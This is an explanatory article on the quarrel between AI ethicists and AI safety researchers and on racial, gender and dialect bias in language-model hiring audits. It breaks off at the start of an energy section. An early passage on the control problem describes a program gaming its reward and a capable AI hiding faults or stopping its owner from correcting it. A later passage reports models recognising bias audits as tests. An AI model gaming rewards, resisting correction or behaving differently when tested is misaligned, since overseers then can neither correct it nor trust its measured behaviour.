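# AI ethicists' criticism of large models and their doubts about existential risk

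## Who the AI ethicists are and how they parted from AI safety researchers

In public debate, "AI ethicists" refers to researchers who study the social harms of artificial intelligence (AI) in use, such as discriminatory hiring software or the exploitation of workers who label training data. The best known are the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell and the linguist Emily Bender, who belong to a critical wing that opposes the race to build ever larger AI models. AI safety researchers work on keeping advanced AI under human control, many because they fear existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Both groups doubt that technology companies will act responsibly, and both want regulation. Even so, they have mostly ignored each other, and since 2023 some of them have quarrelled in public.

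### The systems in dispute

A large language model is a program that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its developers feed it very large amounts of writing and adjust its internal numbers to improve its predictions. In post-training, they then use human ratings or automatic rewards to shape how the model answers and acts. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. A model becomes an agent when developers give it tools, such as a browser or a command line, and let it carry out many steps towards a goal.

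Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a disputed term for AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Both terms describe a level of ability that people hope or fear AI will reach, rather than a particular design.

The control problem is how people could keep an AI more capable than themselves from acting against their interests. Ordinary software has a smaller version of this problem, because designers can seldom specify exactly what they want. For example, a customer-service program rewarded for every complaint it closes may learn to close complaints without resolving them. The owner of this program can notice the fault and change the reward, but safety researchers worry about a system so capable that it could hide the fault or stop the owner from correcting it.

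### Two fields with different roots

*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) traces AI ethics to research on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory and the social study of science and technology. The field's two main conferences, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), both began in 2018. A typical paper might examine whether a lending program turns down one group more often than another, whether rejected applicants can appeal, and who is responsible for the mistakes.

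Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the separate origins of the safety field to Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who both treated AGI as a threat to human survival. In 2016 Dario Amodei, now the head of the AI company Anthropic, and five colleagues turned such worries into an engineering agenda in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They listed five problems: avoiding harmful side effects, preventing systems from gaming their reward, supervising work too extensive for people to check, letting a learning system experiment safely, and keeping systems reliable when conditions differ from training. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, has strongly influenced the field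 and funded much of its work.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) points out that safety researchers have no peer-reviewed conference entirely of their own. They publish through company laboratories, in preprints and blog posts, and on two web forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, so an ethicist who reads only conference proceedings will miss much of what they write.

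Such training affects how researchers interpret the same failure. If a program ranks women below equally qualified men, a safety researcher is likely to say that its designers gave it the wrong objective (imitate past hiring) and to look for a better one. An ethicist is likely to ask who made those past decisions, why anyone chose to automate them, and what the rejected applicants can do about it. Bristow and colleagues find a deeper cause of the quarrel in the groups' different estimates of how likely uncontrollable AI is. Safety researchers generally expect that, if the technology keeps developing, people will eventually be able to build agents that nobody can control, while ethicists generally consider this impossible or negligibly likely in the foreseeable future. In weighing harms, safety researchers also lean towards protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations,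 and ethicists towards protecting those who already carry the heaviest burdens.

### The Parrots paper and the departures from Google

In 2020 Gebru and Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team. Gebru, Mitchell, Bender and others wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a critique of the bias, energy use and apparent understanding of ever larger language models. They use "stochastic parrot" to mean a system that strings words together by probability without reference to meaning. According to Fortune (2020), Gebru's co-authors were four other Google scientists and a researcher at the University of Washington. The version published at FAccT in 2021 lists only four authors: Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and "Shmitchell", a pseudonym for Mitchell.

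Google already used a large language model in parts of its search engine. Both sides agree that the company asked Gebru to withdraw the paper after she and her colleagues had submitted it to a conference (Fortune, 2020), but they disagree about almost everything else.

Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, gave the company's version in an email to staff. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, he wrote that the authors had sent the paper for internal review one day before the deadline instead of the usual two weeks, and that the reviewers found it "ignored too much relevant research". In the part of the email in Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru*, Dean wrote that Gebru then set conditions for staying, including that Google name everyone he and the research vice president Megan Kacholia had consulted about the paper. He wrote that she would leave if Google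 refused, and that Google accepted "her decision to resign".

Gebru describes her departure differently. The Los Angeles Times' *Google AI ethicist says she was fired after challenging company on diversity* (2020) reports that she had asked Kacholia for an explanation and said she would plan to resign after a transition period unless there was more discussion of the paper. She also wrote to an internal mailing list for women that documents about diversity were useless because nobody at Google would be held to account. The next day she learned by email that she no longer had a job there. Google closed her accounts immediately, according to Data Center Dynamics.

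These accounts largely agree on the sequence of events. In both, Gebru set conditions and spoke of leaving at a later date, and Google ended her employment at once. Dean called this a resignation because she had offered to leave, while Gebru called it a firing because she had not yet left. The email with her conditions has never been made public, so outsiders cannot tell how firm her offer was. But Google chose when and how she left, which counts in favour of calling it a firing.

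Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021. By 2023 she was chief ethical scientist at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others to use. Gebru went on to found the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (DAIR), whose researchers work from several continents, according to Common Dreams' *Women Fighting Authoritarianism and Corporate Power Honored With Right Livelihood Award* (2026). The affair left a lasting grievance among ethicists, who complain, in Bristow and colleagues' summary, that companies penalised people for raising algorithmic harms and later funded, or at least voiced support for, the concerns of safety researchers.

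### The letters of 2023

The quarrel became public on 28 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter asked whether people should automate away all jobs and create nonhuman minds that might outnumber and replace them. It also asked, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" (reproduced in Daily Nous, *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, 2023). More than 2,000 people signed within days, including the Turing award winner Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, and the count later passed 30,000. The letter cited the Parrots paper in support of its case.

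The paper's four listed authors did not welcome the compliment. DAIR (2023) published their reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, on 31 March. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as marking synthetic media so that people can tell it from real media, and said they had proposed the same themselves. But they wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations. They described the harms of AI as "real and present" and attributed them to the acts of the people and corporations that deploy automated systems. They therefore wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

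They also objected to the letter's philosophy. Axbom (2023) quotes the four describing the Future of Life Institute as a "longtermist organization" sympathetic to dreams of enhanced posthumans, space colonies and trillions of digital people. Longtermism is the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority. Mitchell also objected on practical grounds, saying in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what would count as more powerful than GPT-4. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she added.

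These objections do not defend the companies. Roytburg and Miller even list the proposed moratorium as a point of broad agreement between the two communities. Both did want to restrain the industry, but their reasons differed more than this suggests. The people who wrote the letter feared what future machines might do, whereas the ethicists who wrote the Parrots paper wanted the public to look at what firms were already doing with present ones.

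On 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and more than 350 others signed a one-sentence statement. Goudarzi (2023) reports that it called for making "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Unlike the pause letter, which also raised concerns about jobs and called for a specific action, the statement mentioned only one danger from AI and proposed no measure against it. Its signatories were more prominent than the letter's, and some ran the companies that were building the AI systems.

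### How wide the gap is

Two research teams have tried to measure the divide. Roytburg and Miller looked at who writes papers with whom. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, including FAccT, AIES and the big machine-learning meetings, and kept every paper that matched at least one of 114 search terms for safety or 102 for ethics. They then used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to remove papers whose main topic was neither, which left 6,442. They labelled papers that matched only safety terms "pure safety", papers that matched only ethics terms "pure ethics", and the remaining 9.5% "mixed". They applied the same rule to label authors based on their papers.

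Among authors with two or more papers, 83.1% of co-authorship ties were between members of the same group. If two groups of similar size had paired off at random, the figure would be about 50%, so authors tended to work within their own group. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors from the network, the figure rose to 90.7%, which shows that ties between the groups depended disproportionately on those few people.

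Roytburg and Miller tested their word lists on 225 papers that they had sorted by hand. The lists caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but had false-positive rates of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics. The language model then removed most of the wrongly flagged papers. In a sample of 120 decisions, it agreed with each of two human annotators more than 90% of the time. But the model only removed papers, and Roytburg and Miller still used the word lists to classify those that remained. "Interpretability" and "testing" are on the safety list, while "transparency" is on the ethics list, so an ethicist who mentions testing an algorithm in an abstract may be classified as mixed. They also count any method that makes a chatbot less likely to produce harmful text as safety work, regardless of its inventors' views on extinction risk.

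Roytburg and Miller's finding that 83.1% of ties stay within one group is hard to reconcile with their own count, in which 51% of authors with at least two papers are mixed. Two people who write a paper together both inherit its search terms, so under the stated rule a purely safety author and a purely ethics author can never have written one together. Since the network does contain ties between the groups, the calculation has apparently put mixed authors on whichever side they lean towards. If so, the figure means that co-authors mostly lean the same way, which their joint papers partly guarantee. It would not support Roytburg and Miller's statement that four in five collaborations join people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics.

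Their figures on distance show the same pattern. Five or fewer steps of co-authorship connect 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers and 16.9% of pairs with one member from each field, but only 15.0% of pairs of ethicists. By this measure, the ethicists are about as far from one another as from the safety researchers.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh instead examined how papers in each field discuss the other. (Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, also has a post at Google DeepMind.) They gathered 3,555 papers up to July 2025: all 1,775 from FAccT and AIES, and 1,780 on safety. The safety papers came from an existing collection, to which they added preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They used OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna to give each paper a score from 1 to 4 for how directly it discusses the other field's positions, and another for how far it combines the concerns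 of both fields. Scores below 3 counted as low.

By this measure, 95.4% of the papers did not engage with the divide. Of the other 163, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh class 72 as coexistence, meaning that they cover both sets of concerns without discussing the other field's positions, and 59 as attempts to bridge the two fields. The remaining 32 rejected the other side outright. Of these, 26 were ethics papers (1.48% of that field's papers) and 6 were safety papers (0.34%), so ethics papers were more than four times as likely to reject the other side.

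To check the language model's scores, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers themselves and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement was mediocre, at 0.48 on the first scale and 0.38 on the second. They then read the model's reasons wherever their scores differed from it and changed their own where the reasons convinced them, which raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62. The higher figures therefore partly measure how persuasive those reasons were. The check was also uneven, covering all 172 papers that the model had first placed in one of the three rare classes but only 100 of the more than 3,000 it had classed as disengaged. If the model had missed one engaged paper in every hundred of those, about 34 would be missing, which would barely change the 95.4% but could double the 32.

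The labels also sound harsher than the scores justify. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as deliberate refusal, but a paper on corrupted training data may have no reason to mention the other field. They define confrontation as an effort to discredit, but one of their examples is the ordinary criticism that people who fear loss of control credit AI systems with abilities that deployed systems often lack. The findings still support the more modest conclusion that most researchers in each field neither coauthor papers with the other field nor write about it, and that open rejection is rare in formal papers. Neither team covered social media, where people are quicker to anger.

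Neither group is uniform. Some ethicists take catastrophic risk seriously, and some safety researchers work on present harms. Of the 59 bridging papers, 21 come from ethics and 38 from safety, and nearly half deal with how to anticipate and frame catastrophe. Ethics conferences now publish work on jailbreaking (getting a model to bypass its safeguards), which was once a safety speciality. Bristow and colleagues call the two camps stereotypes and also criticize the usual terms for them. They note that bias is hardly a "short-term" problem if it will persist for the foreseeable future, and that discrimination by police software is a safety issue for the person arrested. The doubts about superintelligence that the press ascribes to "AI ethicists" are best documented for the wing around Gebru, Bender and Mitchell, and the average author at FAccT may not share them.

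### September 2026

The old argument returned to the front pages after Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, left Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI researching pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence, and that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. According to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10% and admitted that the company had no plan yet for making a superintelligence safe. Both men added that current models pose no threat of extinction.

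According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, Coxon left Anthropic after only four months and gave up his shares by leaving before the six-month mark, which makes it hard to dismiss his warning as marketing. He also said he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he feared what the pressure to win would do later. His testimony is good evidence of what people inside the laboratories believe, but much weaker evidence that they are right.

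Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable" on the BBC programme Newsnight the next day. In the British magazine Prospect, Bender objected to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She said broadcasters treated insiders with awe, whether they predicted wonders or doom, and labelled the critics sceptics.

On 30 September the Right Livelihood foundation in Stockholm named Gebru one of four winners of its yearly award, which journalists call the alternative Nobel Prize. Right Livelihood's *2026 Announcement* (2026) commends her for "challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence" and for technology "rooted in justice, lived experience and human agency". The foundation also sides with her on the events of 2020. BOL News' *Pakistani human rights lawyer wins ‘Alternative Nobel’ award* (2026) summarises the foundation's account, which says that Google fired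 her after she refused to retract the paper or take her name off it without certain guarantees.

She used the attention to repeat the position from 2023. On 1 October, in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she argued that the leaders of AI companies market "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent and lobby to police themselves so that existing laws will not make them liable. She found claims of existential risk overblown. "What is actually happening," she said, "is regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules that should restrain it.

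## Bias in large language models

In AI research, bias usually means a systematic difference in how a system describes or treats groups of people. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, trace bias in language models to how developers gather text from the web. They argue that every stage of this process favours people who already dominate public discussion, and that gathering more text therefore doesn't make the data more representative.

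### How the web becomes training data

Young people and people in rich countries have better internet access, so they produce more of the online text used to train models. Some groups also face more hostility online than others. Bender and colleagues cite research on several cases in which Twitter suspended people who had received death threats and left the senders' accounts open. People who leave a site because of such treatment stop adding to its text.

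Developers choose which web pages go into the training data. OpenAI built the training set for GPT-2, one of its early models, from pages that Reddit users had linked to. A 2016 Pew survey found that 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Surveys of the people who write Wikipedia, another common source, have found that 8.8–15% are women or girls. Programs that collect pages by following links also tend to miss small communities. For example, older people in Britain and the United States discuss age discrimination on blogs that few other sites link to.

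Filters narrow the collection further. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a program to pick out web pages that resembled the GPT-2 set, Wikipedia and a collection of books, so the tastes of Reddit users also shaped a much larger dataset. Another dataset, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, leaves out every page that contains any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them related to sex. This removes pornography and some hate speech, but it also removes pages where gay and transgender people use words such as "twink" among themselves, including some of the text that describes these groups positively.

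A dataset is fixed once it is finished, so it becomes outdated as society changes. As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and more quickly, and they revised articles on earlier shootings to connect the events. A model trained on older text would reproduce the older account, a problem that Bender and colleagues call "value-lock". They doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up. Developers now replace their models far more often than they expected, though a new dataset still contains decades of older writing.

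Finally, Bender and colleagues warn of "documentation debt", which developers incur when a dataset has no description and is too large to describe afterwards. Outsiders then can't find out whose writing it contains or trace a harmful output to its source. Testing the finished model only partly makes up for this, because auditors can test only for the prejudices they think of, and they usually start from the categories in American discrimination law. Automatic toxicity scores are also unreliable, since some rise when a sentence merely mentions a marginalised group. They recommend budgeting for documentation from the start and collecting only as much text as the budget can cover.

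The participation figures are not enough to support this argument. Reddit users chose the links, but other people wrote most of the linked pages, and a survey of who takes part doesn't measure what they think. Bender and colleagues claim that white supremacist and misogynistic views are more common in the training data than in the population, but they infer this from the selection process rather than measuring it. Later work supports the point about filters more directly. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), African American English makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major datasets, and filters remove it disproportionately.

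### Goldberg's objection about size

Yoav Goldberg, a researcher in natural language processing, endorsed most of the paper but thought its subtitle, "Can Language Models Be Too Big?", was the wrong question. Goldberg (2021) argues in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* that a small model trained on bad text can be just as racist or sexist as a large one and just as hard to interpret. He warns that if the public learns to fear size, it may wrongly trust small models. Gebru answered on social media that the paper counts the amount of training data as part of a model's size. Goldberg replied that the paper shows only that a large dataset isn't automatically diverse, which gives no reason to prefer a small dataset to a large one of equal quality.

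Goldberg is right that most of the harms don't require a large model. But he assumes in his reply that somebody can establish the quality of a very large dataset, which Bender and colleagues doubt. A team can read and describe several thousand documents, but not several billion. One reader of his essay added that outsiders need expensive hardware to study the largest models, which discourages research into their biases.

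Goldberg also accused the paper of one-sided politics. He read it as asking for models that reflect the world as its authors would like it to be. He thought it was at least as legitimate to want a model that reflects how people use language, and noted that a program can't detect slurs if it has never encountered any. Several readers objected that the paper lists risks for developers to weigh and doesn't prescribe what a model may produce. Goldberg added a note accepting that this reading would remove most of the disagreement. One of these readers also pointed out that text scraped from the web doesn't faithfully represent how people use language, so a model trained on it wouldn't meet Goldberg's own standard.

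### Portrayal, allocation and the early measurements

Researchers distinguish harms of portrayal, in which a system demeans or stereotypes a group, from harms of allocation, in which it affects who gets a job, a loan or medical care. A program that makes every nurse in its stories a woman causes a harm of portrayal, even if nobody loses a job. As an example of allocation, *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) cites the Amazon model, exposed in 2018, that had learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". The presence or absence of stereotypes in a model's free text doesn't establish whether the model will reject members of a group.

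Gebru became known for a study of face analysis, before language models became the main concern. She and Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether a face is male or female. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) reported error rates of up to 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Two existing collections of test photographs consisted of 79.6% and 86.2% lighter-skinned people, so an average score on them would have hidden much of the problem. Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a new collection, balanced by sex and skin type, and reported each group's errors separately.

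For language, the standard early measurement was the Word Embedding Association Test, which Aylin Caliskan and colleagues introduced in 2017. Language programs of that period represented each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, and gave similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. The test compares two lists of target words, X and Y, with two lists of attribute words, A and B. For each target word w, it calculates

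s(w) = average similarity of w to the words in A − average similarity of w to the words in B

where similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The size of the bias is then

d = (average s over X − average s over Y) ÷ standard deviation of s over all the target words

Suppose that X contains "physics" and "chemistry", Y contains "poetry" and "dance", A holds male words and B female words. If "physics" has an average similarity of 0.5 to the male words and 0.2 to the female words, its s is 0.3. Let the other three words, in order, have values of 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. The averages are then 0.2 for the sciences and −0.2 for the arts, the standard deviation is about 0.22, and d is about 1.8. A value of 0 would mean no difference, and with lists of equal length d can't exceed 2. (These numbers are invented to show the calculation.)

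The survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) compares such measures to the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists infer people's associations from how quickly they sort pairs of words. Several studies found that programs trained on ordinary text have associations resembling those of human test-takers, according to *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). This finding fits the Parrots paper's account of where bias comes from. It does not yet show whether these associations affect decisions, and a link between "man" and "engineer" may reflect who holds the jobs as well as what people think of women.

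### Models that pass explicit tests

Companies keep the vectors of their newest models private, and post-training teaches chatbots to reject openly prejudiced statements. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, therefore turned the association test into a prompt. (The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published a later version in 2025.) The prompt gives the model two labels, such as "girl" and "boy", and a shuffled list of words, and asks it to write one label after each word. The score is

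bias = share of the first label's words that fit its stereotype + share of the second label's words that fit its stereotype − 1

The bias score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no pattern. In one typical answer, GPT-4 assigned five humanities and two sciences to "girl", and five sciences and two humanities to "boy", for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43.

Bai and colleagues found stereotyped associations in GPT-4 and seven other models from 2023 and early 2024, although GPT-4 had done well on the usual bias tests. On a benchmark of questions that lack the information needed for an answer, it had correctly chosen "not enough info" 98% of the time instead of relying on a stereotype. Across 33,600 prompts, Bai and colleagues found 19 of 21 stereotypes in the models' word associations, and those about race were strongest. They also asked the models to make decisions between two people. GPT-4, for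 example, more often recommended that the Black candidate apply for a job as a secretary and the white candidate for one as an executive. The decisions were also biased on 19 of the 21 stereotypes, but less strongly than the word associations.

Part of the racial effect may have little to do with people, because the highest scores came from the words "black" and "dark", which English also uses for bad moods and bad luck. The effect was smaller with African and Arab names and disappeared with Asian and Hispanic ones. Psychologists also still dispute what the Implicit Association Test measures in humans. The decision results are harder to dismiss, because an employer might use a model's recommendation of a lower-status job.

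These experiments also bear on Goldberg's objection. Larger models tended to show stronger associations, but the bias in their decisions had no clear relation to size. Newer models that reason before they answer may be less biased. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* reports that such reasoning reduces implicit bias in some cases. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT pointed out the bias in its own word pairs as soon as it was asked how it might be wrong.

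### Prejudice against a dialect

Developers know to test for bias triggered by obvious cues such as names and racial labels. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), published in *Nature* later that year, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues looked for racism triggered by a subtler cue, African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. They borrowed a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners judge the same message in two dialects. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into Standard American English, plus 2,000 unmatched tweets in each dialect. The prompt quoted a tweet and asked what its writer tends to be like, without mentioning race. They compared the probabilities that twelve versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, assigned to various adjectives, jobs and verdicts.

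When the prompt openly named African Americans, GPT-4 produced adjectives such as "passionate" and "intelligent". When it only quoted African American English, the top adjectives included "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant". The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they chose conviction in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in Standard American English. For defendants guilty of murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for Standard American English. These results show that dialect alone can change the output in a harmful direction, but they don't predict real sentences, because no court decides cases this way.

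Within families of models that shared a design and training data, larger versions showed less open prejudice but more prejudice against African American English. This is the best evidence against Goldberg's claim that size is irrelevant, though it comes from models several generations old. Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained further with human feedback. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the adjectives for African Americans rose from −0.22 to 1.05 when the prompt named the group. For speakers of the dialect, it rose only from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could easily be due to chance.

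Newer models still have the problem. In early 2026, Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam gave 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, yes-or-no questions about short texts. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) reports that changing a text from standard to African American English lowered the share of "yes" answers by 77 percentage points for professional tone and 31 points for "hireable." Both shares fell in all 19 models, and the drop for hireability was statistically significant in 14 of them. Some of the answers on tone may simply reflect how employers view the dialect, but a screening program that reproduces their view would still pass the discrimination on.

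Törnberg's dialect test used only 35 pairs of texts. He created the African American versions by systematically inserting typical dialect features, which may have made those features more frequent than in ordinary writing. Many applicants use standard English in a résumé, so the gap would matter more where a program reads chat messages, interview transcripts or social media. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) finds larger gaps when a model compares two dialects directly than when it rates them separately.

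In a separate experiment with about four million answers, Törnberg changed only the first name in a short biography. All 19 models rated people with Black or Arab names as more hireable than people with white names, by an average of 3 points for Black names and 8 points for Arab names. But they tended to rate people with minority names as less self-disciplined. Törnberg suspects that developers corrected the bias that auditors check most often and left less visible ones in place.

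### Why hiring audits disagree

Most hiring audits of language models copy a method from labour economics, in which researchers send employers applications that are identical except for the name. In the classic experiment, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding ones. Auditors of a language model put the applications in a prompt instead of sending them to employers.

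Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the largest such test. They gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles, matched to real advertisements for entry-level jobs, and asked whether to invite the candidate to a phone interview. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. The pattern for sex was similar, with GPT-3.5 favouring men by 1.92 points and ten of twelve later models favouring women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but they tested only one model from the older generation. Their results also vary within a generation. One small Llama model from 2024 favoured Black names by 3.0 points, while a larger one from the same year showed no significant gap.

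Other audits have found mixed results. In a benchmark cited by *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models were up to three times as likely to hire a woman as an otherwise identical man, yet recommended paying women less, in some cases about 89 cents for every dollar paid to a man. The same model can therefore favor a group in one decision and disadvantage it in another. According to *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), a large experiment by An and colleagues (2025) found higher scores for women's names but lower ones for Black men's. Averaging scores for each race across men and women could hide this difference. Evidence from India is also mixed. One study found that models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often, and another found no significant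 effect of caste, region or sex in interview transcripts.

Two audits from September 2026 attribute part of the disagreement to the tests used. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated candidates one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, candidates with Black names scored 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, and shortlisting rates differed by 0.2 percentage points, which is compatible with no difference. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, an effect at least as large as any effect of race they measured.

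Vohra and Ravikiran also found that the models usually recognised an obvious audit. When given identical applications under different names, the models always declared a tie, and when asked what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. They also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby, so the ties alone don't prove that the models were hiding a preference. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on a disguised test, in which the applications also differed in quality. This test ruled out a penalty larger than about 0.05 places in the hiring rankings, but it couldn't rule out larger penalties in lending or triage. Names were the only cue they used, so their results don't contradict Törnberg's findings on dialect.

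*Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) shows how a test can create the bias it reports. Chen and Xiao wrote 620 versions of Australian résumés that differed only in a section on interests and community work, and ran them through nine openly available models. When the prompt forced a choice between two candidates, minority candidates appeared to be selected at 0.39 times the rate of Anglo candidates, which would look like severe discrimination. When the prompt allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie at least 94% of the time and the gap disappeared. The models could work out an applicant's background in about 76% of cases, even without a name, but the suitability scores they gave differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100.

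These audits provide little evidence that current models generally penalize applicants with Black or female names. The gaps are mostly small and often favor these applicants. The evidence of prejudice against African American English is much more consistent, but it comes from artificial tasks and fewer texts.

### Whether post-training solves the problem

Open prejudice has declined in newer models, and their defenders argue that post-training removes the bias models learn from web text. Gao and colleagues attribute the shift in name-based bias to post-training, but they didn't test this by comparing the same model before and after it, and developers also change the training data between versions. Post-training can also add bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites evidence that reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during post-training, are about 4% less accurate on average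 with text in African American English and often give it lower scores.

The Parrots paper accepted that further training might update a model's values if developers chose the data carefully and could tell whether the training had worked. Törnberg's results suggest that developers can do this when the problem is known and has a simple test. They have had less success with prejudices that are harder to spot, as the Parrots paper's argument about auditing would predict. Favouring minority names doesn't solve the problem, since it replaces one form of unequal treatment with another.

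### The comparison with human decisions

Employers discriminate too, so a biased model might still discriminate less than the people it replaces. Gao and colleagues compare their results with a field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms and found a gap of 1.6 points in favour of white names. By this measure, GPT-3.5 was slightly worse than human recruiters, and most later models were closer to equal treatment.

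The comparison is rough because the same gap in percentage points is a larger relative difference when callback rates are low. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, a 3.2-point gap was large because employers called back only about 6.5% of the applicants with Black names. Vohra and Ravikiran's models shortlisted 56% of candidates, so a 3.2-point gap would mean shortlisting one group only about 6% more often.

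Numbers of this kind also don't measure how many people one program can affect. A prejudiced recruiter affects the applicants to one firm, who can apply elsewhere. If hundreds of firms buy the same screening software, an applicant may face the same prejudice at all of them. But a company can test a program thousands of times and correct it, which it can't do with a recruiter. This advantage depends on whether anyone outside the company can check the result.

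### What would settle the matter

None of these audits observed a model choosing among real applicants. To find out whether newer models discriminate less in use, researchers would need access to the software as employers, banks and hospitals run it, with the same instructions and settings. They could then insert matched applications among real ones, varying names, dialects and other signs of background. As Vohra and Ravikiran recommend, they should ask the question in several formats and add a disparity of known size to check that the test can detect it. Repeating the same test on older and newer versions would distinguish a real improvement from a change in method.

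To compare the software fairly with people, an employer would have to assign applications at random to human recruiters, to the software, or to recruiters who see its recommendation. Researchers could then compare who gets interviews and jobs under each method, for each combination of race and sex, and later how well those hired perform. For loans and medical care, the equivalent outcomes are repayment and patients' health. These outcomes matter because selection rates alone don't establish whether treatment was fair, since the groups may differ in relevant qualifications.

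Companies hold most of the records needed to study how their software treats real people. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, and the European Union's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk. Lawsuits may force companies to disclose more. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software most of the largest American firms use, must face claims that it discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. If the case goes forward, the plaintiffs can seek data on how the software treated real applicants.

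## Energy, carbon and water

The Parrots paper discusses the environment before bias. Bender and colleagues wrote that at the scale of the newest models "the first consideration should be the environmental cost". They argued that training ever larger models emits too much carbon, and that the people who suffer most from a warmer climate seldom benefit from the models. The dispute has since widened to include everyday use of the models and the power and water that data centres take from surrounding areas.

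### The original case

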